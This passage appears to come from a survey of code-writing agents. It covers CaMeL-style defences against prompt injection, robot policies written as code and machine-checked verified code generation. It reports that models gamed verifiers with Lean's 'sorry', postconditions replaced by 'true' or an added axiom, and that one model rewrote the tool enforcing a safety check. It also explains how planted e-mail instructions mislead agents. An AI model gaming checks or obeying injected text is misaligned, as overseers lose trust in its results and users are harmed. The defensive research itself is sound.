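Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. On a separate test where every task needed only one call, the formats were much closer, so most of the gain seems to come from loops, conditions and stored results. Weak models benefited little, and the best open model solved fewer tasks with code (13.4%) than with JSON (15.9%). These models are now old, but the advantage of code grew with model ability. By 2026, Fu and colleagues were describing agents that write their own temporary tools, tests and reusable skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

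A program is harder to vet than a single call. A refund request contains two values, and a rule can check both. In the loop, the number of refunds and their amounts depend on what `find_orders` returns, so nobody can work out the total from the program alone. The runtime can still check each refund as the program reaches it, but if the total passes the daily limit, the program stops partway, after refunding only some customers.

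CodeAct also lets a program use existing Python packages, so nobody has to write a special tool for every task. But then only the isolation of the machine, and no longer the list of functions, limits what the agent can do.

### Planning before reading

In step 5, the result of a call goes back into the model's prompt. If the result is a customer's email that contains instructions, the model may follow them as if the employee had written them. This problem is known as prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who named it, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text and ignore them in another.

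CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", avoids the need for the model to make this distinction. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented it in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request but no outside data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
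- The quarantined model is a second language model, which reads e-mails, files and other outside text. It has no tools and returns only a value of the type that the program specifies, such as an e-mail address.
- The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches a record to each value of where the value came from and who may read it.
- The policies are short Python functions, written by people. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the relevant policy the arguments and their records, and the policy returns "allow" or "deny".

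Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner's program amounts to this:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address?", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Reminder", body="We meet tomorrow")
```

When the program reaches the last line, the interpreter has these records:

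| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | An incoming message | No |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `email` | No, because it derives from `email` |
| Subject and body | The program, which the planner wrote from the request alone | Yes |

The policy allows an e-mail only if the recipient's address is trusted, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user to approve this one. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, the interpreter would send the reminder without prompting. A rule can also use the list of permitted readers to stop a confidential document from going to a trusted address whose owner isn't permitted to read it.

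Willison proposed dividing the work between two models in 2023, without the records and policies. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding the weakness in his version. Text in the e-mail could not add a step to the plan, but it could mislead the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which the program would then have used.

### What CaMeL guarantees

In the notation used earlier, *x* contains only the user's request. The e-mail belongs to *s*, which is used only when the interpreter computes E(*a*, *s*). An e-mail can therefore affect the program's values and which branch runs, but it cannot add a line to the program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

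Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of the protection comes from this separation. They used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants work with data that may contain planted instructions. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and a planted instruction, the attack would require a tool call or file read that a program for that task would never contain, so the separation generally defeats it without any policy. Stopping the other 47 depends on the records and policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 629 runs across the whole benchmark, and *AgentSys* (2026) also reports a success rate of zero.

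### The cost in completed tasks

The same safeguards prevent CaMeL from finishing many legitimate tasks. The AgentDojo results vary widely:

| Source of the figure | Tasks CaMeL completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller, citing the original evaluation | 67% | none given |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | 51 of 97 for their own system |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks only | 18 of 48 (38%) | about twice as many with the policies off |
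| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 for the system it proposes |
| *AgentSys*, with GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 63.5% with no defence |

Most of these figures come from researchers with a competing system, and the tests used different models. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test, so the lowest figures may understate what a well-tuned version of CaMeL can do.

The results of Nikolaou and colleagues help to explain the losses. CaMeL and their own system both failed 22 of the 97 tasks because the program did not do what the user had asked, and a better planner might reduce these failures. Both blocked another 17 tasks, although the test data contained no planted instructions.

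How much an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the choice of policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies in one runtime. One forbids consequential calls whenever the agent's context contains untrusted content, and the other restricts calls based on the provenance of the data. The agent completed 33.2% of the tasks under the first policy and 62.5% under the second, and attacks succeeded in less than 1% of cases under both. On this benchmark, at least, the stricter policy added almost no security.

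### What the interpreter cannot check

A bad plan passes CaMeL's checks if it uses trusted values. If the planner misunderstands the request and writes a reminder for the wrong day, the reminder's text counts as trusted because it came from the program. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is harmless, but Tallam and Miller object that a user might paste in a message that someone else wrote.

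Policies can be wrong too. The operator has to write and maintain one for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect this to produce duplicated and inconsistent rules in organisations with hundreds of tools. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking such policies through, and he is nervous about systems that expect ordinary users to do so.

The records show where a value came from but not whether it is right. The quarantined model may extract the wrong Bob's address from a legitimate e-mail, and if the user approves the address without checking it, the reminder goes to the wrong person.

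Some tasks also legitimately depend on outside text. If a user asks the assistant to pay the bill described in a file, the payment has to depend on the file, and the file's record cannot show whether the bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of tracking information in general, not a fault in one design.

CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter catches every forbidden data flow, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps. The interpreter updates a value's record only on the branch that the program takes, even though skipping a branch can also reveal information. It also runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. In 2026, agents reached systems outside their intended limits, so a guarantee of this kind depends on how well the runtime is designed.

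### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, as the program runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the program before it starts. One of their examples is an agent that responds to security alerts and can disconnect a computer from the network, but only after a person approves. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule is

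**AG**(`call_isolate_host` ⇒ `request_ir_approval_called`),

where **AG** means "on every path, at every step". CaMeLoT turns the program into a graph of states, and a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through such a graph, looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the path and rewrites the program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo.

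Temporal logic can also express the requirement that an open incident ticket eventually be resolved or passed on to the response team. A check on individual calls cannot enforce this, because the violation is the absence of a call.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules of this kind and a faulty plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules CaMeL was not built to express, so the comparison shows what the extension adds, not how often real plans go wrong. In a further test, the user told the agent to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan.

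CaMeLoT still needs CaMeL at run time. It could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, but others depend on facts that the program does not contain, such as who can currently read a shared file. It also treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

An optional step looks for bad plans by turning the user's request into rules as well. A language model fills in one of ten fixed forms, such as "*b* only after *a*", and ordinary software converts the form into logic. The software rejects forms that name nonexistent tools, but it cannot check whether the model chose the right form. Logic solvers likewise cannot check whether a problem was translated correctly into logic.

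### A proven interpreter

To address the gaps in the tracking, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, except where the program explicitly permits it. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, and it holds for any program the model writes. The operator still has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

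To permit an exception, the program uses an instruction called `endorse`, which marks an untrusted value as acceptable. The bill in the file would need this instruction. The planner has to write each `endorse` before it reads any outside data, and a reviewer can find every exception by searching for the word, but a planner could still endorse too freely.

On the banking tasks, an agent built in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both with the same task and planted instruction. In that task, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file. With endorsement switched off, this attack failed, but the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks.

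### Agents that use a screen

Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to write the whole program before the agent looks at the screen, so the program has to cover whatever might be there, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. When it runs, the program queries a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen and picks a branch based on the answer.

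| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of each computer-use program never runs, because it covers situations that do not arise. A person could in principle approve the plan in advance, but reading 213 lines takes much more work than reading the three lines about Bob.

On 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the design succeeded on 28% at the first attempt and on 57% when given five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent without the defence. The researchers also tried FIDES, a related design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that calls the planner again at every step while hiding what the tools return. FIDES performed about as well on a smaller set of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

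The plan still prevents anything on the screen from adding an action, but CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks. A call to `send_email` has a recipient that a rule can check, whereas a click has only coordinates, and the same coordinates could open a menu or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out. If the vision model misreads the screen, the program can take the wrong branch, and the interpreter will run that branch as written.

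## Robot policies written as code

A command to a robot is easier to check than a click because it can specify a speed, a distance and a target, which ordinary software can compare with limits. These limits matter more for robots because nobody can undo a collision. In robotics, a policy is the part of the system that chooses the next movement from sensor readings. Many recent policies are trained neural networks, but in *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the policy as a Python program.

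### From a command to a movement

The model in most of their experiments was Codex, and the process has five steps:

1. Engineers write the functions that the program may use. Some report what the camera shows, such as `detect_object`, and others move the robot, such as `set_velocity`.
2. The prompt lists these functions and gives a few examples. Each example is a command in ordinary language, written as a Python comment, followed by a program that carries it out.
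3. The user's command goes at the end of the prompt as another comment, and the model continues the text with code.
4. Other software searches this code for functions that nobody has defined, and the model writes each of them. The search then covers the new functions too.
5. The software rejects code that contains an import statement, a name beginning with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. Python runs whatever passes, and the functions it calls move the robot.

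When the command was to move rightwards until the robot sees the apple, the model wrote:

```python
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The Python code calls the detector. If the detector finds no apple, the code sets a sideways speed of 0.1 and calls the detector again. A later command was to do the same thing faster, to the left and with a banana. The model changed the object, doubled the speed to 0.2 and reversed its sign to change direction. Nobody had specified how much faster to go, but a person can read the number the model chose and change it.

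The model can write a rough outline of a program first and fill in missing functions afterward. For a command to stack blocks in an empty bowl, the model wrote a program that called `stack_objs_in_order`, which did not exist. It then wrote that function as a loop around an existing function that picks up one object and puts it on another. On 37 robot programming problems, writing missing functions this way raised the share that Codex solved from 81% to 95%.

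### What a reader can see

The apple loop specifies the direction, the speed and the condition for stopping, but it doesn't limit the distance. If the detector never reports an apple, the robot keeps moving right. There is also no command to stop when the loop ends, so whether the robot halts depends on how the engineers wrote `set_velocity`.

`detect_object` calls a trained vision model whose workings the code doesn't show. This program has the same weakness as ViperGPT's, since the code would look the same if the detector mistook a tomato for an apple. Liang and colleagues write that inaccurate detections could explain many of their failures on real robots. One detector found blocks more reliably when the program's query was "square" rather than "block".

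Some answers are hidden even though they stand in the code. In one example, the table holds a blue bowl, a red block, a red bowl and a blue block, and the request is for the "sea-colored block". The model wrote:

```python
ret_val = 'blue block'
```

As with the vegetables in PAL's program, the model made this choice before it wrote the line. When asked for the leftmost block, the model wrote a more informative program that looked up each block's position and picked the one furthest left. A person can check that rule, and it still works after someone moves the blocks.

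In longer programs, a function called `parse_obj` turns a description into the name of an object by having the language model write a second program. The model writes it only when Python reaches the call to `parse_obj`, so someone who approves the main program before the robot moves has not yet seen the code that decides which block the robot will pick up.

When asked why it had stopped moving, the robot said it had seen a banana. This was true, but the language model had written the answer as a fixed sentence for the loudspeaker, and no code connected it to the loop that controlled the robot's movement.

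### Success rates in 2022

Liang and colleagues measured success on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, running each task 50 times. They compared their method with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. Some test commands, colours and positions had appeared in the prompt or in CLIPort's training, and others were new.

| What was new in the test | Tasks with several steps: CLIPort | Tasks with several steps: code | Tasks about positions: CLIPort | Tasks about positions: code |
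|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| Colours and positions | 36.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Colours, positions and commands | 0.0% | 80.0% | 1.3% | 62.0% |

CLIPort, the trained policy, was better at precise placement when everything was familiar, but it was nearly useless with new commands. The test made the tasks easier for both methods. The simulator signaled to CLIPort when it had succeeded, and without that signal its average on familiar tasks fell from 85.8% to 33.0%. The programs got object positions from a scripted detector, so they avoided the errors that had caused trouble on real robots. The researchers also had real robots draw on a whiteboard, rearrange objects on a table and fetch things in an office kitchen, but they published no success rates for these tasks.

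"Code as Policies" reports several limits. A program can do only what the available functions allow. Codex struggled with commands much more complex than the examples in its prompt, such as building a house out of blocks. The method also assumes that every command is feasible, and nobody can tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

### How much the functions do

The functions in these early systems contained a lot of human skill. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the success came from them by giving 12 language models the same seven tasks with different sets of functions. Some sets had a single function for a complete grasp, while others had only the basic parts, such as a solver that works out the joint angles for a given hand position. Average success rose steadily as the models were given more ready-made functions. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs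 by hand from the basic parts, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time, a rate no model matched on its first attempt.

The models did better when they could run a program, read the output and write another. They did worse when the feedback included camera images than when it was only text output, but better when it included a written description of what had changed in the scene. An agent that used these descriptions, a library of nine functions taken from earlier successful programs, and several drafts per step matched or beat the handwritten programs on four of the seven tasks.

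### Comparison with vision-language-action models

The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, a trained network that takes camera images and a command and outputs movements directly, so there is no program to read. Some of these models write out their reasoning first, but that reasoning may not be what produces the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning that improved its driving. The predicted route often got better even though the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

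A driving model would pass the editing test, which Python programs pass automatically, if it turned right when someone changed its written decision from "keep to the lane" to "turn right". Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train for this directly, so they trained a second model to score how well each written step fits the one before it.

Neither approach has the higher success rate in every test. Fu and colleagues compared their program-writing agent with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 30 simulated tasks. When they swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 succeeded in 17% to 38% of trials, depending on the group of tasks, and the agent in 12% to 26%. When they changed the command, for example from the moka pot to the frying pan, π0.5 could rarely follow the new instruction and succeeded in only 0% to 1% of trials, while the agent succeeded in 14% to 18%.

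Newer systems do much better. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present URAI, in which one language model writes robot tools in code, such as a complete pick-and-place movement. A second model looks at the camera images, calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The table sets URAI, with Claude Opus 5.5 choosing the tools, beside the trained policy with the best average on the public leaderboard of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark:

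| Task | Best trained policy | URAI with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 57.3% | 40% |
| Pour balls into a vase | 45.3% | 60% |
| Fold clothes | 80.0% | 40% |
| Swap blocks | 38.7% | 80% |
| Stack blocks | 69.3% | 80% |
| Average | 58.1% | 60% |

URAI had only five attempts per task, and the leaderboard uses a different procedure, so only the largest gaps are informative. Those gaps fit the usual view that trained policies are more dexterous with soft materials and that programs are better at tasks with a definite order of steps. π0.5 averaged 18.7%, so trained policies also differ greatly from one another.

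In one clothes-folding system, the folding tool's code contains the movement, but the language model itself chooses each point on the images. Four models using the same tool succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. A person who chose the points for that tool succeeded in 4 of 5, so the movement was mostly adequate and the models' main difficulty was choosing where to pinch the cloth. They often chose the tip of the sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing.

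Programs are easier to correct than vision-language-action models, which generally need new demonstrations and more training. To adapt the tool to cloth, one of the researchers described the problems in ordinary language and a model revised the code seven times. One change replaced the typical height of the cloth layers with a value near the highest, so that the fingers let go above a layer already folded. Ge and colleagues did not record the time and tokens the revisions took, so a saving over retraining is plausible but unmeasured.

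### Deciding in advance or after each step

Ge and colleagues tested whether the second model's decisions between tool calls mattered by removing them. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 inspected the scene, made dry runs and then wrote one program that called the same tools and branched on their results. The program ran without the model and succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, compared with 28 of 50 when the model decided after each call.

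A person can read the complete program before anything moves, but it works less than half as often. URAI allows an intermediate level of control. With Opus 5.5, it made 3.5 tool calls per attempt, each lasting a little over a minute, compared with almost 22 when the same model directed the fingertips itself. One person could approve every call at URAI's rate, but would have to check the chosen point against the image.

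Letting the model choose every movement can also give high scores. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of Astra on 12 benchmarks. Astra first studied demonstrations and wrote notes and helper programs. It then chose each action, or short series of actions, based on the current images. On RoboDojo, it scored 81.9% when allowed ten times the normal number of steps, about three times its score within the normal limit. The extra steps helped because Astra could notice a failed grasp and try again. The helper programs are readable, but the model decides internally each time whether to use one.

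The extra attempts are hard to make on real robots, where safety rules, mechanical limits and lack of time restrict them. The scene may also change while the model is working out its next action. On eight kinds of robot, Astra was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

### Programs revised on a real robot

A program written in advance can be reliable if its author has learned from failures. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Opus 5.5 wrote a program for a two-armed robot, ran it, inspected the result and revised it. The model could also ask a person to guide the arms through the task by hand, or test an idea in simulation. For each task, a person could reset the scene for the robot's own trials at most ten times. The researchers then froze the program and ran it 30 times with no language model involved.

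The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%) over eight tasks, including plugging in a charger, uncapping a bottle and packing shoes. Packing bread was the least reliable, at 25 of 30. Average times ranged from 0.97 to 2.27 minutes, with no waiting for a model to answer. The study did not compare the programs with a vision-language-action model, and the RoboDojo leaderboard gives no times for trained policies, so these results don't show which approach is faster.

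These programs did far better than those Ge and colleagues had models write in advance. The tasks and robots differ, but the most likely reason is the hours of physical trials on a single task. For control, freezing the programs matters as much as their score, because the same rules that passed 30 trials will run next time. A person can also read those rules. They still depend on perception software, so the measured success rate may no longer apply with a new lamp or a differently shaped plug.

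### Checks on the movement

Code as Policies checks programs for imports and forbidden names, which protects the computer but not the robot's surroundings. A program that sets the speed to 10 instead of 0.1 would pass this check. Several other safeguards address the robot's movement.

Motion planners, which compute a path for the arm, can check it for collisions and for positions the arm cannot reach. The programs in *CaP-X* call such planners. URAI's underlying software checks the complete path, including the approach, against limits on the joints and the geometry before the arm moves. Ge and colleagues report success, time and tokens, but not how many dangerous paths this check stopped. They do report that a different check, in the first version of the pick-and-place tool, mistakenly rejected every attempt to pick up the shirt because it classified the shirt as a large rigid object. The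 programming model then rewrote the tool to accept cloth. A limit is weaker when the model can rewrite the code that enforces it.

Formal rules can cover more than collisions. Signal temporal logic, a relative of the notation that CaMeLoT uses for the order of tool calls, can express conditions on measured quantities over time. For example, a rule could require the arm to move slower than 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within a metre. Software could check a planned path against the rule before the arm moves, or monitor the sensors and stop the arm if it breaks the rule. Either way, the rule works only if the system detects the person. Fu and colleagues cite research in which notations of this kind made robot plans more reliable. The trials of Code as Policies, URAI and ACE-CaP-0 counted completed tasks, not broken rules, so they don't show how many unsafe movements such a monitor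 would catch.

Simulation lets a program fail where it can't break anything. *ACE-CaP-0* compared three ways of using it to develop the charger program:

| Use of simulation | Success on the real robot | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 3.7 hours |
| Ten rounds of simulation, then straight to the robot | 0% | 3.5 hours |
| Whenever the model chose, between real trials | 100% | 2.6 hours |

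The program developed entirely in simulation could not grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind areas at close range, so the model had probably tuned the code to measurements that the robot could not make. Each row comes from a single development run, and in the middle condition the model also received its demonstrations at the start. A run with that change but no simulation had a success rate of 53.3%. Simulation is therefore useful for rejecting a path that hits an obstacle, but a program that passes still has to be tested on the robot.

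Limits on speed and force belong in the controller, the software that drives the motors, where they apply whatever the program does. In a test by Robocurve that Ge and colleagues cite, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, even with a cap of 25% of full speed and a maximum of 20 calls. A speed cap softens collisions and gives a person more time to press the stop button, though it does not prevent wrong movements. URAI's own robot had no force regulation, which its developers list as a limitation. In Code as Policies, the function for picking up objects from a table lowers the gripper until it detects contact, so programs that call it get that protection, but programs that set velocities directly do not.

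## Programs written together with a machine-checked proof

A robot program that succeeds in 30 trials can still fail in the next one, because trials cover only the situations that arose. A proof covers every input the specification allows. Green's prover had to find such proofs itself. In verified code generation, a language model writes the program, the proof and sometimes the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the result.

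### How the checker works

A specification usually consists of a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that removes the element at position *k* from a list. The precondition is that *k* is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the output is one element shorter, the elements before position *k* stay the same, and those after it move one place to the left.

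*AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that systems differ in how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, the model adds hints to its program and a solver works out the rest of the proof. In Lean, the model writes the proof as a series of commands.

The most important hints are loop invariants, which Dijkstra thought people had to invent. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with *a* = 0 and adds or subtracts 1 in each of *m* rounds. The claim to prove is that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*. ChatGPT-4o proposed the invariant that *a* lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1 at the start of round *j*. The verifier checks that the invariant holds before the loop, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the claim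 when the loop stops. The last check failed because the model had left out that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1. The loop stops when *j* exceeds *m*, so without that bound the verifier could not rule out a much larger *j*. After other software pointed out the faulty step, the model added the bound and the proof succeeded.

If a model guesses a proof wrong, the checker rejects it and the model can try again. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that a model has some chance of proving a true statement but no chance of getting a proof of a false one past the checker. Nobody therefore has to read the proof or trust the model's claim that it is correct.

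A machine-checked proof is reliable only if the checker is sound and the model cannot change the statement it has to prove. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) list ways around the checker, some of which models used in their experiments. A model can write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or replace the postcondition with `true`. Simple software can block both. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept a proof only if its statement is byte-for-byte identical to the one their software generated and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The limit on axioms would have blocked a proof in which GPT-5 added the conclusion of a logic problem as an axiom.

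### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the model writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `|b|` is the length of the output. This postcondition requires the output to be in order, meaning that whenever position *i* comes before position *j*, the number at *i* is no larger than the number at *j*.

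The program returns an empty list for any input, including 3, 1, 2. An empty list has no elements that could be out of order, so the postcondition is true and Dafny accepts the program.

The specification lacks a clause stating that the output has the same elements as the input:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. For the input 3, 1, 2, the multiset of the output is empty and that of the input has three members. The clause is false, so Dafny rejects the program. Weaker versions of the clause would let other wrong programs through:

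| Postcondition | Wrong output it allows for 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, same length | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same values, ignoring repeats | 1, 2 |
| In order, same values, each the same number of times | none |

Green's definition of sorting had the weakness in the third row. *Loop invariants* (2012) gives the full specification, with both clauses. The extra clause makes the proof harder because the model now has to write a real sorting algorithm and show that no step loses or duplicates a number. *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012) reports that automatic provers have trouble with the usual definition of "same elements", which requires a one-to-one matching between the lists. It is easier to prove that swapping two elements never changes the contents, and then sort using only swaps.

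### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" for writing verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on most of the usable ones, generally with five attempts per task:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
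| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The task sets overlap but aren't identical. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus is harder partly because its proofs must deal with machine integers, which can overflow, and Lean is harder partly because models' training in it was mainly on mathematical theorems. Adding an English description to the specification did not help.

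Ye and colleagues scored code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 Lean tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% and a good specification for 52.3%, but found a proof for only 4.9%. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 161 Lean problems that required a specification that provably matched a hidden reference and a program that provably satisfied it. Models solved at most one problem from start to finish. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the problems to newer models with better tools and more time, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59.

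The change was even faster on VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems in Rust from May 2026. Its developers reported these scores for GPT-5.5, with one attempt per problem:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 92.18% |
| Write the specification | 48.31% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 13.95% |
| All three | 5.29% |

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had restated the specifications for Lean as 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The team had built the verifier it was testing, and the conditions were easier, since each agent could submit a proof up to 40 times and run Lean without limit between submissions. But when the team gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it solved all but one. Better models account for much of the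 change. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for about $0.50 each.

### Proofs of too little

When models can produce proofs this easily, a high verification rate means little unless the specifications are good. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked only basic properties, such as that the program finishes, not whether the answer was right. The earlier system's example prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions.

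A postcondition can also be too weak to rule out wrong programs. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the condition `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. They also tested their own system, which always ties the proof to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

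People make such mistakes too. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) describes a program in an existing benchmark that should report whether a list is sorted. The postcondition required the answer "true" for every sorted list but also allowed it for unsorted lists, so a program that always answers "true" would pass.

Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, which people had written and reviewed, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P, then Q". This error turns "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" into "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Other errors made the specification too weak. Claude produced a verified program for 34 of the 80 or so faulty problems.

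On the same short problems, the models themselves wrote specifications that were valid readings of the description for up to 98.8% of entries. Models did most of the judging, although the researchers inspected Claude's results. Real software is much harder. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, built verified versions of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help:

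| Help given | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% |

The second and last rows are averages over three verification systems. A model also wrote the correct specifications, but it worked from the human fix and its tests. When Claude had only the issue and the existing code, 56% of its specifications passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little of the required behaviour. A typical fix touches several functions, and Claude would specify some of them correctly and leave the others unconstrained.

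Writing the specification in English instead gave little protection. With a correct specification in structured English, Claude's patches passed the hidden tests for 97.8% of the issues, but only 80.0% survived a search for inputs where they behaved differently from the human fix. With formal specifications, also requiring a proof lowered the score by only 0.9 points.

### Finding weak specifications

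One way to test a specification is to check whether it rejects wrong answers. If a program must remove the element at position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Ye and colleagues also supply the wrong outputs [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], each of which violates a different clause of the specification. A specification that accepts any of them is too weak. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model generates the wrong answers, concentrating on boundary cases and off-by-one results. For the sorting program, the empty list would be an obvious wrong answer to try.

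Another test changes the program instead. The software replaces a plus with a minus, say, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may not cover what changed. *SpecSyn* (2026) measures a specification's strength by the share of altered programs it rejects. Amaral (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. Because some changes make no difference to what a program does, she read through some of the altered programs that still passed. She found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

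Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, since any conclusion can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, that passed a check by translation back into English even though its assumptions could not all be true. The researchers now replace each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and rerun the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. Sosso and colleagues found a related gap in CLEVER's scoring, which accepts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either.

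All these tests need someone to know which answers are wrong. That is easy for 3, 1, 2, but a model that misreads a request may write a specification and tests that share the mistake. *Intent Formalization* (2026) concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Users may also not have decided exactly what the program should do. Sosso and colleagues judged that the descriptions of 13 CLEVER problems allowed a valid reading different from the reference, often for inputs at the edge of what the program should handle. In the 1970s, both the proof and the specification were obstacles. The proof is now often the easier part, but there is still no proof that the specification matches what the user wants.

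### What specifications leave out

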